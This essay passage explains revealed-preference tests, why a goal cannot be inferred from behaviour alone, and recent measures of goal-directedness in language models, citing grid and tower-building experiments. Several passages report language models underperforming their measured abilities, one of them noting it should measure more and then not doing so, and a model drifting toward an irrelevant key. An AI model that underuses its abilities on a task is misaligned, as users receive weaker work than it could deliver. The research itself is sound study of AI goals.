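In other words, when she bought xₛ, a basket that she had shown she liked at least as much can't have been cheaper. Afriat's theorem, as Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states it, is that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the amount of food makes every one of those choices the best within its budget. A third equivalent condition is that there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ with

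uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every s and t

Here uₜ is the score of the basket xₜ, and λₜ acts as the shadow price of income in that situation. For the shopper's two baskets, the condition requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −20λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −20λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both shadow prices are positive.

Passing the test doesn't identify the goal. The shopper would have passed if she had bought 50 kilograms of rice and 25 of lentils on Monday, and 25 of rice and 50 of lentils on Tuesday. Those choices fit the score ln x + ln y, where x is the rice and y the lentils, but they also fit a score equal to the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. If rice then cost £1 and lentils £4, she would buy 50 kilograms of rice and 12.5 of lentils under the first score, but 100 of rice and no lentils under the second.

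Two purchases are also a weak test. A shopper who picked a point at random on each day's budget line would contradict herself only one time in nine, by buying less than 33.3 kilograms of rice on Monday, when it was cheap, and more than that on Tuesday. Researchers therefore need many budgets that cross one another, and they need to know how often random choices would pass.

### How consistent are people and language models?

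Most people contradict themselves at least once in a long series of choices, so researchers measure how severe the contradictions are. The usual measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It is the largest fraction e for which the contradictions disappear when we count another basket as a real alternative only if it cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The shopper who contradicted herself scores 0.8, because each basket she rejected cost 80% of her budget. A trader with access to both days' prices could buy each basket for £80 and sell it to her for £100.

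Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Measures of how much money a trader could extract avoid this technical flaw, but they can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. In an experiment, each customer made 22 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts with different exchange rates, knowing that only one account, picked at random, could pay out. The researchers also had records of their meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months.

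| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no contradictions | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People clearly more consistent than their own choices in shuffled order | 77% | 23% |

For the last row, the researchers kept each person's budgets the same but shuffled how she had divided her spending among them. In the supermarket, fewer than a quarter of customers scored clearly higher than their own shuffled data. The supermarket average of 0.946 is therefore much weaker evidence of maximising than the experiment's 0.941. People's scores in the two settings were also uncorrelated, so those who chose consistently between accounts were no more likely to shop consistently.

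Shoppers' tastes may change over two years, and such a change looks just like a contradiction. Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017), in *Testing consumer theory*, avoided this problem by comparing different people at the same time. The Bavarian State Opera sent letters asking for donations to a youth project. The letters offered extra money from a rich donor, on terms that varied at random. One version added 50 cents for every euro given, and another added €20 to any gift. The two offers are worth the same for a gift of €40, and the first is worth more for larger gifts. If people care about what the project receives, gifts of at least €40 should be at least as common under the first offer. The results were consistent with 13 of 14 predictions of this type, and the choices of at least 80% of donors fitted GARP.

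A high score doesn't show that anyone weighed up the options. Someone who spends half her budget on each good out of habit scores 1, as does the shopper who maximises ln x + ln y. *On the relation between rationality and consistency* (Caliari, 2026) found that less sophisticated people often followed simple rules and so looked consistent, while more sophisticated people deliberately randomised and looked inconsistent.

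Language models do well on these tests. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave four models choices between risky accounts. GPT and DeepSeek averaged 1.000, Qwen 0.980 and Llama 0.953, while averages in comparable experiments with people ranged from 0.881 to 0.980. When choosing how to divide money with someone else, the models averaged between 0.968 and 0.999, and people between 0.860 and 0.967.

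GARP applies to a single chooser, but a model can play many roles, so it is less clear whose consistency these scores measure. Andrews cites a study in which giving a model a persona, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, made its choices substantially less consistent. He suggests testing a model within one role at a time, since nobody has shown that its answers in different roles ought to agree. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject of the choices. The budget is also only a sentence in the prompt, so the model loses nothing by choosing badly.

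### When nobody knows the limits

The shopper's purchases on Monday and Tuesday ruled out a goal only because we knew what she could have bought. Suppose the shop had limited each customer to 20 kilograms of lentils on Tuesday, and nobody had recorded the limit. The score 0.2 ln x + 0.8 ln y would then fit her purchases on both days. On Monday she maximises it by spending £20 on rice and £80 on lentils. On Tuesday she would like 80 kilograms of lentils but can buy only 20, so she spends the remaining £80 on rice.

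An observer could equally say that her tastes had changed overnight, or that comparing prices was too much trouble. Biologists face the same difficulty when an animal falls short of a model's optimum, because they can't tell from the shortfall which of the model's assumptions is wrong.

AI researchers face this problem when they try to learn what people want by watching them. Reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Most versions assume that people either choose the best action or make random errors according to the softmax rule, with errors that lose more reward being less likely. The random-error assumption fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. If someone keeps eating biscuits while trying to give them up, a method that relies on this assumption would infer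 that they care more about biscuits than about giving them up.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without assuming anything about people's mistakes. They model a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer knows only the complete policy, which includes what she would do in situations that never arise.

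Even this is not enough to rule out a single reward function. For any R, there is a planner that turns it into π. Suppose a woman orders coffee whenever a café has it. Three accounts of her fit perfectly:

- She is a perfect maximiser of a reward that gives 1 to whatever her policy does and 0 to everything else.
- She is a perfect minimiser of the opposite reward, which gives −1 to whatever her policy does and 0 to everything else.
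- She has no goal, since every action has a reward of zero, and her planner produces the same policy whatever the reward.

Raising the price of coffee or hiding it at the bottom of the menu wouldn't help to choose between the three accounts, because the policy already includes her response to such changes and all three predict it. The trick also works on sensible accounts. If a planner p and a reward R explain her behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that does with −R exactly what p does with R.

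It matters to anyone who wants to help her which of these accounts is right. An assistant that believed the second, for example, might bring her tea. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits all the evidence.

### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

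Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies its planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But each account of the coffee drinker needs only that program and a line or two more, such as an instruction to give a reward of 1 to any action that matches the policy. All three are therefore about as short as an account can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward of a sensible account adds little more than two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell what a person wants from its opposite.

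They also argue that an account most people would accept is considerably longer, because it has to describe biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture about humans and needn't hold for other systems. The shortest description of a good chess program may well be that it searches for winning moves. Even then, simplicity hardly favours that description over "no goal, but it does whatever such a search would do", which is barely longer.

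People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions they didn't learn from observation. The definition of an optimiser includes one, that the system tends to do whatever best achieves its goal. This rules out a coffee drinker who always picks what she wants least, but not one whose goal is to do exactly what she does. We therefore still need to restrict the possible goals, perhaps to ones about what she drinks.

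An experiment can reveal much more about a system's goal once the observer has made some assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, but Bob has been playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats hers. She calls instead of folding. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he will. An observer could distinguish these opposite goals by secretly showing her that Bob's hand was weaker. Assuming she acts sensibly on what she knows, she would then call if she wanted his money and fold if she wanted to flatter him.

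Looking inside Alice would also work. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. The programs make the same choice in this hand, but anyone who read them could tell which one had the goal of winning money. This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance, and nobody has labelled the variables in a brain or a neural network.

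### Measuring goal-directedness

Instead of looking for the goal a system really has, some researchers measure how well a particular goal predicts what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, imagine a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or the right end. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 to the mouse and no cheese 0, and the mouse has no habit of going left or right, the softmax rule predicts this rate when T, which sets how many mistakes to expect, is 0.46. The measure compares this prediction with a coin toss:

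average ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1/number of actions)

For the mouse, the first part is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325, and the second is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The difference is 0.37 nats. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that ignored it would score zero. The score measures evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in nine trials out of ten, that result is about 40 times as probable for a mouse that wants cheese, with T at 0.46, as for one that chooses at random.

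Changing the scale of the goal makes no difference. If the cheese were worth 2, the best T would double and the score would stay the same.

To answer the triviality objection, MacDermott and colleagues leave the system's own actions out of the goal. If the goal could be about turning left and right, any policy that always did the same thing in the same situation would get the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it did. The mouse's goal is therefore about whether it gets cheese. For the same reason, they expect to learn little from measuring how strongly a language model's behaviour is directed at the text it writes.

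The measure doesn't distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. A mouse that avoided the cheese 90% of the time would also score 0.37, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that making the score negative for any system that does worse than chance would fix this.

The score can also favour the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers calculated the best policy for reaching any square in a goal area of a grid, and then enlarged that area from one square to four. The score for that goal fell, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. When they instead had a computer search for the goal that best predicted the policy's moves, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that included only those squares predicted its moves better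 than the goal it was designed for.

A score of 0.37 also doesn't reveal why the mouse fails one time in ten. It may have a poor sense of smell, which is a constraint, or it may not care very much about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring ability first:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with its abilities − random result)

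Suppose a separate test shows that the mouse can tell by smell which end has the cheese only 90% of the time. Its goal-directedness is then (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 1. If the test shows instead that the mouse can always tell, its goal-directedness is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

In one set of experiments, language models had to build towers from blocks. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement contained a random error. The researchers first asked each model only for the height of a block, to see how accurately it could estimate it. They then asked for the tallest possible tower of two blocks, and simulated how tall the towers would be if the model estimated heights as accurately as before.

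Most models fell short of what they could have done. Every model took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when its only task was to find a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and remarked that it should probably take more measurements, but took none. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models ranked similarly across several tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. AI companies have since replaced all these models with much more capable ones.

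The correction for ability doesn't remove every alternative explanation. Everitt and colleagues measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its prompt, but developers may also have trained it to keep its answers short. A model that stops measuring early could therefore be making the best trade-off it can between tall towers and short answers. The method also assumes that models try at least as hard on the small tasks as on the large one. If they don't, it underestimates their ability and overestimates their goal-directedness.

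### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples concern goals that behaviour can't affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese does no better than one that wanders at random. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, nobody can tell from its route whether it wanted to be swallowed. The measure MacDermott and colleagues use gives zero in such cases. This is reasonable if zero means what MacDermott and colleagues intend, that there is no evidence of a goal, rather than that there is no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves think such problems would be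 easy to fix.

Their more serious objection is that goals have no definite level of detail. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It may want cheese now, or be equally content to get it later. Each description fits what it does in the corridor, and adding a condition to any of them produces another goal.

Experiments can settle some of these questions. Suppose a researcher replaces the cheese with bread in half the trials, and the mouse also goes to the bread 90% of the time. The goal of getting food then scores 0.37 over all the trials. The goal of getting cheese scores 0.18, because it predicts nothing in the trials with bread. Experiments can't rule out every alternative, but that is true of most scientific claims.

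The argument does show that "How goal-directed is this mouse?" has no answer until someone specifies the goal, the situations and the baseline. That doesn't make the answer subjective, because two researchers who agree on all three will both give the mouse 0.37. Similarly, a passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or to the ground, but anyone who measures it relative to the ground will get the same result.

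Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that compete for the cheese and respond to each other. Working out each mouse's best strategy then requires assumptions about what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes impossibly long. This is a serious practical problem for measuring the goals of AI agents that work in groups, but a quantity can be objective even if it is hard to calculate. In simple cases, an observer can record the second mouse's behaviour and treat it as part of the first mouse's surroundings.

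They think looking inside a system doesn't help, because different internal states can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals in general, since many different sets of weights can often compute the same function. Researchers have had much more success with activations, which they used to decode and alter the Sokoban network's plans.

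Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. They would rather watch how agents behave in realistic simulations, without defining goals first. This could reveal dangerous behaviour whatever its cause, but observers would still have to decide what to record and which changes to try.

### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI lets anyone download, navigated grids, and they also examined the model's internals. The model was given the whole grid, so it never had to explore. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the route rather than favouring a particular direction.

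In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. An observer who saw only these runs couldn't tell whether the model picked up keys to open doors or would pick them up anyway, so the researchers removed the door and left the key in place.

| | Key needed for a door | Key with no door |
|---|---|---|
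| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Moves that were optimal | 98.7% | 97.2% |
| Runs in which the model took the key | 100% | 17% |
| Non-optimal moves that went towards the key | – | 75% |

The model mostly ignored the useless key, so its main goal seems to have been the square named in its instructions. But it took the key in about one run in six, and three-quarters of its few mistakes were moves towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, perhaps from text about games, and didn't always suppress this association.

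They also built grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The model took the key in 67% of runs. This is weaker evidence of a competing goal, because picking up the key did not lengthen the route. A system whose only goal was to reach the goal square could still favour either route.

A wrong move can also come from a wrong belief. To investigate this, the researchers trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations, and drew a map from the predictions. The maps were about 75% accurate. They usually placed the model and the goal within a square or two of their true positions, but showed walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate picture of the grid, in which case a constraint on information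 would explain many of its errors.

The figure needs some caution, because with only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes match an inaccurate map by luck. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than they fitted the decoded maps (87% compared with 82.5%), so the maps can't have captured all the model's information about the grid. After the model had reasoned about its move, the maps' accuracy fell to about 60%, while a probe for its next move improved from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model's activations apparently then held less information about the grid and more about the next move.

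Researchers would have to change the map and see the moves change with it to show that the model uses such a map. Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. Replacing them in a single layer, at the points in the text where the probes had read the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or just before the model gave its answer.
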